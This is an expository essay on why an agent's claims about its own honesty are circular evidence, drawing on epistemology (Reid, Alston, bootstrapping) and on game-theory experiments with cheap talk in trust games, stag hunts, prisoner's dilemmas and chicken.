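# Judging whether an agent can be trusted: what it says about itself and what it does

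## Why an agent's word about its own honesty is circular evidence

Anyone who relies on an agent, meaning a person, organisation or machine that chooses what to do, needs some idea of how it will act. A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, a government whether its treaty partner will keep to the terms, and a company whether an AI system will follow instructions when no employee is looking. The usual way to find out is to ask the agent or watch it. A shop owner who is about to leave a new manager alone with the till can ask him whether he takes money, or she can count the till every evening for a month. Asking is quick and nearly free, and it can cover situations that have not come up yet. But the manager's answer seems useful only if he is honest, which is what she wanted to find out. Counting the till does not depend on his word, but it takes time, and she still has to make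 assumptions to draw conclusions from a month of full tills.

The owner wants to know the manager's *strategy*. In game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, a strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, including those that never arise. So a manager who would steal only from a till holding more than a thousand pounds has a different strategy from one who would never steal, even if the till never holds that much while he works there. The manager's answer to the owner's question is a *self-report*, an agent's own statement about its plans, dispositions, past conduct or honesty.

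Economists study a simplified version of the owner's problem called the *trust game*. An investor starts with 2 units of money and an allocator starts with none. If the investor keeps her money, the game ends. If she hands it over, it grows to 8, and the allocator can either split it equally, so that each has 4, or keep it all. An allocator who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again keeps it all. An investor who foresees this keeps her 2, and the allocator gets nothing, when they could have had 4 each. An investor who wants the highest average return hands over the money if she thinks the chance of a split is above one half, because she would get 4 if he splits and nothing if he doesn't, compared with a certain 2 if she keeps it.

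In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players are tempted to betray each other. They choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Say each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In either game, the quality to look for in the other player is *trustworthiness*, the disposition to do what others are relying on one to do, even when betraying them would bring a larger gain. Before either game begins, a player can ask whether the other is trustworthy.

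### Where the circle lies

Suppose the investor does ask, and the allocator answers that he will split the money. If she takes his word, her reasoning runs like this:

1. The allocator says that he will split the money.
2. When the allocator says that he will do something, he does it.
3. So he will split the money.

Nothing here is circular. The difficulty is where she is to get the middle premise, which covers a good deal: that he means what he says, that he knows his own mind, and that he will not change it with 8 units in his hand. If she can support it from elsewhere, say from other investors who have dealt with him, then his answer is useful, because it turns a general fact about him into a prediction about this case. Without such support the argument hangs in the air. So she might try to get the missing premise from him too, and ask whether he is an honest man:

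1. The allocator says that he is honest.
2. What the allocator says is true.
3. So he is honest.

This time the middle premise already contains the conclusion. Outside evidence of his honesty rescued the argument about his plans, but it doesn't help this one. Other investors may well vouch for him, but once they have, she already knows he is honest, and his saying so adds nothing. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it "would be ridiculous" to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking for the man's own word. Barnett (2013) quotes and examines the passage in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*

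An agent can be honest without being trustworthy, like a thief who admits to being one, or trustworthy without always being honest, like a loyal friend who lies about his age. If the investor had good evidence that the allocator never lies, but none about how he handles money, she could believe him when he said "you can trust me with it" because she would already have reason to think he was telling the truth. Usually, however, an investor who doubts that the allocator is trustworthy also has reason to doubt his honesty. An allocator who would break a promise for 4 extra units stands to gain 8 by making that promise, since he gets nothing without her money.

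The philosopher William Alston named this fault epistemic circularity. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he distinguished it from logical circularity, the plainer mistake of including the conclusion among the premises. In an epistemically circular argument, the conclusion is not a premise, but the person using the argument must assume it to accept the premises. The investor's argument about honesty is logically circular when she writes it out in full. Few people do that. They hear "I'm an honest man" and believe it without noticing the step in between. The circularity is then epistemic, because in practice they rely on the speaker's honesty to conclude that he is honest.

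### What a claim of honesty is worth in numbers

So far, the listener has believed what she hears. She can instead treat the allocator's answer as a clue and ask how much more often honest people give it than dishonest people do. This is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means no evidence. To update her confidence, she states it as odds (a 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, a 10 percent chance odds of 1 to 9) and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

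The limiting case appears in an old family of logic puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A visitor asks a stranger whether he tells the truth. A knight truthfully says yes. A knave also says yes, because the true answer is no and he always lies. Since both types are certain to give the same answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the answer doesn't change the visitor's confidence that the stranger is a knight.

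The ratio climbs once some liars fail to give the liar's answer, whether because they balk at it or because they cannot bring it off. Suppose that every truth-teller says "I tell the truth" and only some liars do:

| Share of liars who say it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards, from 50% | Confidence afterwards, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 56% | 12% |
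| 50% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 92% |

The investor in the trust game needs better than even odds that the allocator will split the money. If honest allocators split the money and dishonest ones keep it, and she initially puts the chance of honesty at 40 percent, a claim of honesty changes her decision only if more than a third of dishonest allocators would not make it. If she starts at 10 percent, more than eight in nine would have to refrain. It is hard to think of a setting in which so many liars would decline to make such an easy four-word claim unless something besides the words held them back.

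The table also assumes that every truth-teller makes the claim, which favors the speaker. Honest people sometimes find the question insulting, or answer it with qualifications. If 90 percent of them would say "I tell the truth" when asked, and 99 percent of liars would, the ratio drops to 0.91 and the claim counts slightly *against* the speaker. To know which case applies, a listener needs to know how honest and dishonest agents of the relevant kind actually talk, and she can't settle that by taking the speaker's word.

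Barnett works through the 50 percent row of the table with an island of knights and fools, where a fool is someone who answers at random. A visitor, Carol, thinks a stranger, A, is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. When A says he is a knight, her confidence that he is one should rise from one half to two thirds. She also asks A about another islander, B, whom she thought equally likely to be either. When A says B is a knight, her confidence that B is one should rise to three quarters. The two figures differ, even though A is no less accurate about himself than about B, because a fool can be wrong about someone else in either direction but can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight. All mistakes in self-assessment therefore favor the speaker, an effect Barnett calls selection bias. The effect doesn't depend on vanity, though vanity presumably adds to it in real speakers.

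Even two thirds may be too optimistic. In Barnett's example, the stranger is equally likely to be a knight, who is always right, a fool, who answers at random, or a knave, who is always wrong. He says that he is perfectly reliable. A knight or a knave is certain to say this and a fool says it half the time, so the probability that he is a knight rises from one third to two fifths. The probability that he is a knave rises by the same amount, and the probability that he is a fool falls to one fifth. But the chance that his next answer will be true, averaged over the three possibilities, is still one half, so his claim does not help the visitor decide whether to believe his directions to the harbour.

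### Track records that a source certifies for itself

A listener who finds one answer too little evidence might collect many. Suppose the shop manager leaves the owner a note every evening saying that the till is full. After a month she has thirty notes, and she concludes from them that he has been honest on all thirty evenings.

Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*. The standard example, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000, is a driver named Roxanne who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* lays out her reasoning. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes, because of the reading, that the tank is full. From these two facts she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She repeats this for many days without ever looking into the tank, and infers from the long run of correct readings that the gauge is reliable.

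Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge works, a reliabilist has to approve of every step she takes and, apparently, of her conclusion. Stewart Cohen extended the objection, concluding, as Titelbaum reports, that any theory of knowledge allows bootstrapping if it lets a source justify a person's beliefs before she has reason to think the source reliable. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge, and Stuchlik distinguishes two forms of it in *Epistemological disjunctivism and easy knowledge*. The first is Roxanne's track-record reasoning. The second takes only a single inference, as when a person sees that a wall is red and deduces that it is not a white wall under red light, although the two would look the same to her.

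Titelbaum proposes that Roxanne goes wrong by running a "no-lose investigation". She begins with no good reason to believe that the gauge is reliable. She knows in advance that nothing she does could give her a reason to think it unreliable, because she will record a match whatever the needle shows. Yet if the gauge is in fact reliable, she is supposed to end up with good reason to believe that it is. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification permits an investigation with these features, setting aside a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

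He illustrates the point with a king who has heard that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if the rumour is false. Giacomo's stories are all true, but the king learns nothing from them because he had arranged to hear such stories either way. Anyone who tells an agent to describe itself as honest, and then treats the description as evidence, makes the same mistake.

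Barnett reaches the same conclusion by arithmetic. If a gauge has five possible readings and picks among them at random, the chance that it is right ten days running is about one in ten million. So a driver who fully believes ten successive readings cannot coherently remain in doubt about the gauge. Her inference on the tenth day that the gauge is reliable adds nothing to what she assumed when she started believing the readings. Likewise, the shop owner's thirty notes are evidence of the manager's honesty only if she believes them, and if she believes each one, she has treated the manager as honest since the first evening.

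Roxanne could avoid the circularity by checking her fuel gauge with a dipstick, and the owner could avoid it by counting the till on a few unannounced evenings. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers have said little about what makes such a check independent. For the owner's purposes, one clear requirement is that the count must be able to differ from the note.

### Whether a listener may trust by default

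Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything one person tells another, and they have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a listener needs grounds for believing it. David Hume thought she does. In the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that their belief should weaken when experience points the other way. Elizabeth Fricker made a similar argument about ordinary conversation in *Against Gullibility* (1994). In her view, a listener is not entitled to assume by default that a speaker is sincere and knows what he is talking about. She must watch for signs of lying or incompetence as he speaks, and believe him only if she finds none.

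Reid's *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) takes the other side, crediting human beings with two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell them. Children trust people before they have any record to go on, and would learn very little if they did not. They become cautious later, as they experience lies. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) adds that if a community's statements bore no relation to the facts, an outsider could never work out what its words meant, and would have no reason to count them as reports at all. Coady also argued that Hume's reasoning is circular. Hume appealed to our experience that reports generally match facts, but no individual has personally checked more than a small fraction of what she believes on other people's word. Most of that experience is other people's, and she knows about it from their reports.

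That is a serious objection to Hume's account of testimony in general, but it doesn't show that any particular speaker is honest. There can be many liars even if most statements in a language are true, and the shop owner was asking whether one particular speaker was honest.

Default trust does not answer the charge of circularity. If the owner has no grounds for doubting the manager, she may perhaps take his word that he is honest, just as she takes his word about his name, but his word adds nothing because she was already entitled to treat him as honest. If she does have grounds, because money has gone missing or because the job puts an unusual temptation in his way, she no longer takes his statements on trust, including his assurance that he is honest. Defenders of default trust and their opponents can therefore agree that the manager's claim to be honest is not evidence of his honesty.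 Reid evidently saw no conflict between defending trust as the natural starting point and ridiculing the idea of consulting a man's own word once his honesty had come into question.

Barnett sides with those who ask for grounds, holding that a listener may believe a source only if she already has reason to think it reliable. He concludes that asking a source about its own reliability is no worse than asking it about anything else. If a stranger may be a knight or a knave, a visitor can't learn from his word alone whether he is honest or whether it will rain. Similarly, an investor in the trust game who knows nothing about the allocator has no more reason to believe "I will split the money" than "I am honest". Evidence from elsewhere that the allocator is honest would make the promise informative, but it would make the claim of honesty redundant.

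*Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (Altschul 2012) argues that philosophers over-intellectualise knowledge when they block bootstrapping by denying that anyone can learn from a source before knowing it to be reliable. This objection is plausible for a child listening to a parent, who knows plenty without ever having thought about whether anyone is reliable. It is much weaker for an investor, an auditor or a safety tester, because they are asking whether the agent is reliable, and it does not seem excessive to require grounds for their answer.

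### Perception, memory and the worry that the argument proves too much

People can't test their eyesight or their memory without using it at some point. If circularity disqualifies the manager's word about himself, it may seem to disqualify the senses too, and an argument that leaves people with no reason to believe their eyes surely contains a mistake.

Alston's paper considers someone who tries to show that perception is reliable by checking a long list of perceptual beliefs. To check a friend's belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the checker has to look, or use a camera and then look at the photograph. However many instruments are used, somebody has to read the last one. So if 97 percent of the beliefs turn out true, that figure itself depends on perception. Alston called a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises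 from that same source, and he thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* finds his case persuasive, and notes that many current theories of knowledge allow people to learn something from circular arguments of this kind.

Alston himself accepted that a circular argument can justify belief in a source's reliability. A person can have good reason to believe that there is a tree in front of her simply because it looks that way and nothing suggests otherwise. She does not first have to establish that her eyes are reliable. If she did, she would also have to establish the reliability of whatever she used to do so, and so on without end. She can therefore be justified in believing her premises before she considers whether her eyes are reliable, and then use those premises to argue that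 they are. But Alston thought such an argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. Nor can it provide what he called fully reflective justification, in which a person defends every premise she uses, and then every premise of that defence. Before long she has to appeal to the very reliability she set out to establish. Alston concluded that no belief can be justified this completely, though he thought people could have knowledge without it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a later reply, argues that circular arguments have further limits and that accepting them as justification has worse consequences than Alston thought. But according to Titelbaum, James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to forbid bootstrapping will end in scepticism.

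The investor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because her situation differs from the perceiver's in the two respects that made Alston lenient. First, she asked because she did not know, and Alston's defence of circular arguments does not extend to real doubters. Second, the allocator's word is not a basic source, since she can speak to people he has dealt with, read his accounts, or start with a small sum and see what comes back. A perceiver who rejects the evidence of her senses has nothing left to reason with, but the investor can disregard the allocator's description of himself and still use everything else she knows about him. Barnett makes a related distinction. He thinks a person may rely from the start on her own faculties, but not on external sources such as gauges and other people.

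Memory is a harder case than perception when someone is judging herself, as when she wonders whether she will keep a resolution. Her recollection and her sense of what she intends are then among the things in doubt, and she cannot judge entirely without relying on them. But unlike Alston's perceiver, she can often check them against something else, such as a diary, a bank statement or a friend's account.

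### A report is also an act

When the allocator says "I am honest", the investor can take the statement into account as she would any other act, without believing it. A man who says in fluent English that he speaks English proves it by speaking, even if he is a liar. Saying "I am honest" does not prove honesty in this way, but it may still be informative, depending on who says it and what else they might have said.

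Barnett points out that asking a stranger about himself has one advantage over Roxanne's procedure of reading a gauge day after day. The stranger might answer no, while Roxanne's procedure could end in only one way. Suppose a visitor to the island of knights and fools starts with confidence one half that the stranger is a knight. She will hear yes three times in four, which raises her confidence to two thirds, and no one time in four, which lowers it to zero because a knight never denies being a knight. Weighted by how often they occur, the two results average one half, where she started. In general, a good answer can raise her confidence only if she risked a bad one, and the size of the increase depends on the size of the risk. On the island of knights and knaves there was no such risk. The philosopher Keith DeRose defended Descartes on similar grounds, suggesting that when reason supports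 its own reliability the result has some value, since reason might have turned out to undermine itself. Barnett replies that a thoroughly deceptive source would also support its own reliability. That reply is right, so asking can weed out agents who answer at random, carelessly or candidly, but not a competent liar who wants to pass.

Unlike an assurance, an admission can be credible even if the listener has no view about the speaker's general honesty. If an allocator tells the investor beforehand that he would keep all 8 units, he is probably telling the truth, because he would have no reason to say so if he meant to share and a strong reason to hide it if he didn't. The same applies to a manager who volunteers that he was dismissed from his last job. In both cases, the listener compares the fact that he said it with what people in his position would ordinarily say, and doesn't have to take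 his word for anything.

A listener who has no other grounds for trusting an agent cannot establish that it is honest by taking its word for it. Further statements that only the same agent vouches for cannot supply those grounds, however many there are. Relying on an agent's report of its plans is no longer circular once support for its honesty comes from somewhere else. The bare claim of honesty can still be evidence in the way a footprint is, if dishonest agents are less likely to make it or less able to make it well. Something other than the claim has to create that difference, such as a penalty, a risk of exposure, or a question that a liar finds hard to answer.

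## When a statement of intention carries information

An investor who hears an allocator promise to split the money can ask, without having to trust him, whether he would have said the same thing if he meant to keep it all. In the trust game he would, because he gets nothing unless she hands over her money. An allocator who means to split has the same reason to promise. If both are equally likely to make the promise, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives her no evidence about which he intends. But people with good and bad intentions don't always say the same thing, and a listener who knows what each stands to gain can often work out when their statements will differ.

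### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it brings the sender no direct loss and no commitment. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such a message can still matter a good deal to the sender, because the listener acts on it. If a misled listener would do something that hurts the sender too, the sender has no reason to mislead her. They therefore think some economists are mistaken to conclude that cheap talk must be worthless.

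In their example, a firm wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs but doesn't know how able she is. Suppose that an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and be bored by the easy one, while a less able Sally would find the demanding job miserable. Whatever her ability, Sally gets the job she wants by telling the truth, so the firm can ask her. If instead the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whether or not she is able. She claims to be able in either case, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

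In a middle case, Sally may want the firm to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she can't do. The firm can't rely on an exact claim from her, because if it discounted whatever she said by ten percent, she would add ten percent first. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the firm can still learn something from vaguer claims. If it distinguishes only between "fairly able" and "very able", a fairly able Sally may not risk claiming to be very able, because she might then get a job she can't do. The further her interests diverge from the firm's, the vaguer her claims must be for the firm to believe them.

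If a listener ignores cheap talk altogether, the speaker has no reason to choose his words with care, so she is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd among people who share a language. They think listeners start from the words' ordinary meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but a speaker can change her intention after stating it, and stating it may itself cause the change.

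### Aumann's stag hunt

The *stag hunt* is a game about two hunters who would do best by working together but are not sure of each other. Farrell and Rabin call them Artemis and Calliope. Each decides in the morning whether to go after a stag, which takes two people to catch, or rabbits, which a hunter can catch alone. In the table, Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
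|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter whose partner goes after the stag gets 9 by joining in and only 8 by chasing rabbits, so unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, she loses by betraying a partner who cooperates. But she may still hunt rabbits if she doubts that her partner will hunt stag. If Calliope thinks that Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from the stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from rabbits, so the stag is better only if *p* is above seven eighths. If each expects the other to play safe, both hunt rabbits and get 7.

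The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that Artemis can't solve the problem by announcing that she will hunt stag. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. Both hunting stag is one, and both hunting rabbits is another.) Suppose that Artemis has privately decided on rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits, so she would like Calliope to believe that she is hunting stag. If she has decided on the stag, she would like Calliope to believe it even more, because she gets 9 if Calliope joins her and 0 if Calliope doesn't. She makes the announcement in both cases. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, phrase the listener's objection as "You would have said that anyway." Calliope learns what Artemis wants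 her to do, which she could already see from the payoffs, but nothing about what Artemis will do.

If Calliope began with even odds, she would need a likelihood ratio above 7 to go after the stag. Aumann's argument implies a ratio of 1, which would leave her odds unchanged.

### Two tests for a stated intention

Farrell and Rabin call such an announcement *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once she thought the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if she wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. They regard a message that meets both conditions as highly credible. For example, when two friends only want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, her message meets both conditions. She gains nothing by sending him to the wrong place, and once she expects him at the place she named, she wants to go there herself.

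If Artemis tells Calliope "I will hunt stag", her statement is self-committing, because she prefers to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to do the same. Aumann pointed out that it is not self-signalling. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" is neither. A sender who expects her partner to believe her and cooperate does better by defecting, and she wants him to believe her whatever she plans to do.

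The third game is *chicken*, named after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, used a version in which both players get 70 if both cooperate (swerve) and 40 if both defect (drive straight on). If only one swerves, that player gets 50 and the other gets 80. Each therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does. "I will defect" is self-committing, because a listener who believes it will swerve, and the sender then gets 80 instead of 70 by driving straight on. But it is not self-signalling, because a sender who secretly means to swerve also wants the listener to swerve, which would get her 70 instead of 50.

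| Game | Statement | Self-committing | Self-signalling | Who would want the listener to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No | No | Everyone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will defect" | Yes | No | No one |
| Aumann's stag hunt | "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No | Everyone |
| Chicken | "I will cooperate" | Yes | No | No one |
| Chicken | "I will defect" | Yes | No | Everyone |

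The last column assumes that a listener who expects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is at least somewhat inclined to return it. A purely selfish listener would defect whatever the sender said.

### What players did in Aumann's game

Farrell and Rabin recognized the strength of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talking would lead the hunters to choose the stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners, for payoffs much like those in the table. In each round, one member of each pair filled in a slip reading "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", where B was the stag, and the other read it before choosing.

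Without messages, players chose the stag 35 percent of the time, and both members of a pair chose it 16 percent of the time. With messages, these figures rose to 91 and 86 percent. Senders announced the stag 95 percent of the time and then chose it in 94 percent of those cases. When Charness gave other students a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation 79 percent of the time but followed through on only 7 of 71 such announcements. People feeling bound by what they wrote therefore does not by itself explain why messages worked in the stag hunt.

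Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of move and message might matter. He found Aumann's argument compelling if a player chooses her move before her message, but thought matters were much less clear if she sends the message first. Charness tested this by having senders write down their choice before they wrote the message, and the receivers knew this. Senders still announced stag 82 percent of the time, but now only 57 percent of those announcements were true, and both players hunted stag in 38 percent of cases. Results varied widely between groups. After an announcement of stag, the senders and receivers in one group chose it 60 times out of 60, and those in another only 3 times out of 46. On the most cautious statistical test, Charness could not distinguish these results from play without messages.

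His counts, unlike the percentages, also show that announcing the stag separated stag hunters from rabbit hunters about equally badly in both orders. Among senders who hunted rabbit, 63 percent had announced the stag when they spoke first (19 of 30), and 66 percent did so when they chose first (63 of 95). Nearly all the senders who hunted stag announced it in both orders, so the announcement had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 when senders spoke first and 1.5 when they chose first. The order did change how many senders hunted stag. A sender who had spoken first and expected the listener to believe her had a reason to hunt stag, whereas one who had already chosen could only describe her choice truthfully or falsely.

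Aumann was therefore close to right about how little words reveal about a decision already made, but words can also shape a decision that is still open. When a shop owner asks a new manager whether he steals, she is usually asking about a disposition he brought with him, and his answer is unlikely to change it. But if she asks whether he will open the shop at eight so that she can send the delivery van then, saying yes gives him a reason to be there.

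Clark, Kay and Sefton got results much more favourable to Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997). Their students in Manchester played on computers, and both members of each pair announced their intentions at the same time. In the first game, the safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second, the safe choice paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise, which gives a cautious player Aumann's motive for lying. When both players announced the risky choice, both kept to it 137 times out of 148 (93 percent) in the first game, but only 32 times out of 130 (25 percent) in the second. The students made much the same announcements in both games, so nobody could have told from the announcements alone which agreements would hold.

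It is not obvious why Barcelona and Manchester differed so much. Charness reran the Manchester payoffs with his own one-way slips of paper, and both players took the risk 84 percent of the time, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, a handwritten statement may feel more like a promise than a keystroke does, and the students may have had different expectations of each other. In both places, messages produced more cooperation than silence did. Blume and Ortmann also found that messages helped groups of nine coordinate in games where everyone did best if all chose high effort.

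### Why people coordinate more than the argument predicts

Aumann's reasoning assumes that the listener works out every implication of the payoffs and believes the speaker has done the same. Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, doubts that many people think this way. He suggests that few players will assume a message influences no one, and rationality alone does not require them to.

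In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling model people who reason only a step or two ahead and tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. The starting point is an imaginary player who chooses at random and honestly says what she has chosen. Suppose Artemis thinks one step beyond this player. She expects Calliope to act at random whatever Artemis tells her, so hunting the stag would earn Artemis 4.5 on average and hunting rabbits 7.5. She plans to hunt rabbits and, having no reason to lie, says so. If Calliope also thinks one step beyond the random player, she assumes Artemis is that honest random player and believes whatever Artemis tells her.

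An Artemis who thinks two steps ahead expects to meet this trusting Calliope. She can get 9 by announcing the stag and hunting it, or 8 by announcing the stag and hunting rabbits, so she announces the stag and hunts it. A Calliope who thinks two steps ahead expects to hear "rabbits", but if she hears "stag" she supposes that the speaker is the simple, honest type and hunts the stag too. Two players who each think at least two steps ahead therefore both hunt the stag, even though the message is not self-signalling.

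In this story, Calliope believes the speaker's message because she already thinks some people are simple and truthful. Her trust isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the speaker vouching for herself, but it could be misplaced in a population where such people are rare.

Researchers disagree about how much a preference for honesty matters. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, modeled players who prefer honesty only when material payoffs are equal. They found that in coordination games where both sides send messages, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that no rival way of playing can displace it. Heller (2013), in a comment also titled *Language, Meaning, and Games*, replied that the result comes from the all-or-nothing form of this preference and not from small costs of lying as such.

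Laboratory messages are also unusually limited. A player who may send only "A" or "B" can't explain her choice. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that bare statements of intention did not improve outcomes at all in their stag hunts. When players could write what they liked, most of them gave a reason for choosing the stag. Crawford reports that such messages led to much better outcomes, and he imagines a speaker who admits that the stag is risky for both hunters but argues that it is still worth trying. The listener can check a reason against the payoffs without relying on the speaker, which she can't do with a declaration of intent.

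None of this makes people reliably truthful. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) tested one-way messages in eight games and found that people used them both to coordinate and to deceive.

### Words and past actions in three games

Duffy and Feltovich compared people's statements and their recent actions as guides to what they will do next. They ran thirteen sessions of 20 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each subject played ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and chicken, never meeting the same partner twice in one game. Each session used one of three conditions. In one, players knew nothing about their partners. In another, from the second round on, the computer picked one member of each pair at random to send a message announcing a choice. In the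 last, the computer showed one member what the other had done in the previous round against someone else. Each point earned gave a one percent chance of winning a dollar.

Duffy and Feltovich expected words to be most useful in the stag hunt and least useful in the prisoner's dilemma, and the value of past actions to vary less across games. In their stag hunt, a player who defected got 55 whatever her partner did, so she had no motive to lure the partner into cooperating. This version therefore does not test Aumann's claim, and they class both of its messages as self-committing and self-signalling.

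| Game | Cooperation, no information | Cooperation, messages | Cooperation, past action shown | Message matched the sender's choice | Past action matched the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 62.8% | 71.7% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 54.4% | 66.7% |

Messages were a better guide than past actions in the stag hunt, but a worse one in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Their accuracy also varied much more, from barely above 50% in chicken to nearly 90% in the stag hunt. Duffy and Feltovich had expected messages to be somewhat more credible in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, but they were less accurate.

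These match rates partly reflect how common cooperation was. Senders in the stag hunt cooperated 83 percent of the time, so an observer who ignored the messages and always guessed "cooperate" would have been right nearly as often as one who believed them. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem, and Duffy and Feltovich's counts are detailed enough to yield them. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders cooperated 140 times and had announced it on 121 of those occasions, or 86 percent. They defected 220 times and had announced cooperation on 115 of those, or 52 percent. Dividing 86 by 52 gives a ratio of about 1.65. The same calculation gives the other figures:

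| Game | "I will cooperate" | Cooperated last round | "I will defect" | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2.4 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.65 | 2.65 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Chicken | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The first two columns give ratios for evidence that the player will cooperate, and the last two for evidence that she will defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders cooperated about 39 percent of the time. A promise to cooperate raised the chance of cooperation to 51 percent, and an observed act of cooperation raised it to 63 percent. An announcement of defection lowered it to 15 percent.

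These ratios pool repeated choices by the same people. The 360 messages in the prisoner's dilemma came from 80 players, each of whom could send up to nine, so one habitual liar could be counted several times and the figures are less exact than they look. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because in each of the four sessions with messages, players who announced cooperation cooperated more often than players who announced defection. The players were also students risking less than a dollar a round, and they sent bare announcements, which may bind people less than a promise or an oath would. Since no player saw both a message and a past action, the experiment does not show which to believe when they conflict.

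### Admissions against interest

The most informative signal in the prisoner's dilemma was "I will defect". It was more informative than a promise to cooperate or the sight of a past defection. Partners cooperated half the time after a promise of cooperation but only 16 percent of the time after an announcement of defection. A player who meant to defect gained 40 points whenever her partner cooperated, so announcing this truthfully instead of promising to cooperate cost her about 14 cents a round on average. Even so, players announced nearly half of their defections in advance.

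Presumably many of the players who admitted they would defect disliked lying, or didn't think it through. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, confirm that people asked about private information reveal more than is in their interest, both in ordinary language and in numbers. Players who meant to cooperate hardly ever said they would defect, and would have lost even more by doing so. Players who say they will defect therefore mostly mean it, whereas both honest players and liars say they will cooperate.

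Charness's stag hunts show the same pattern more strongly. By his counts, senders who played safe were nearly 30 times as likely to announce the safe choice as senders who played stag, whether they announced before or after choosing. Senders who played stag were only about 1.5 times as likely to announce stag as those who played safe. Few senders made the unfavourable announcement that they would play safe, only 15 in one order and 33 in the other, so the exact size of the larger ratio means little, but the gap between the two is very wide. A listener should generally give more weight to a speaker's unfavourable statements about himself than to his favourable ones.

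She should do so only if the speaker expects to lose by the concession. In chicken, "I will defect" sounds like a confession but is a threat, and its ratio was only 1.1. Players announced it 148 times, and in 84 of those cases they backed down and cooperated. The threats did not work, since partners cooperated half as often after hearing one as after hearing an offer to cooperate. But the senders presumably hoped to gain by them, which is enough to make such a statement poor evidence. Farrell and Rabin describe an able worker who claims to be less able because she wants to idle in the easy job. A shop manager who tells the owner that he is hopeless with figures may likewise be preparing an excuse for money missing from the till.

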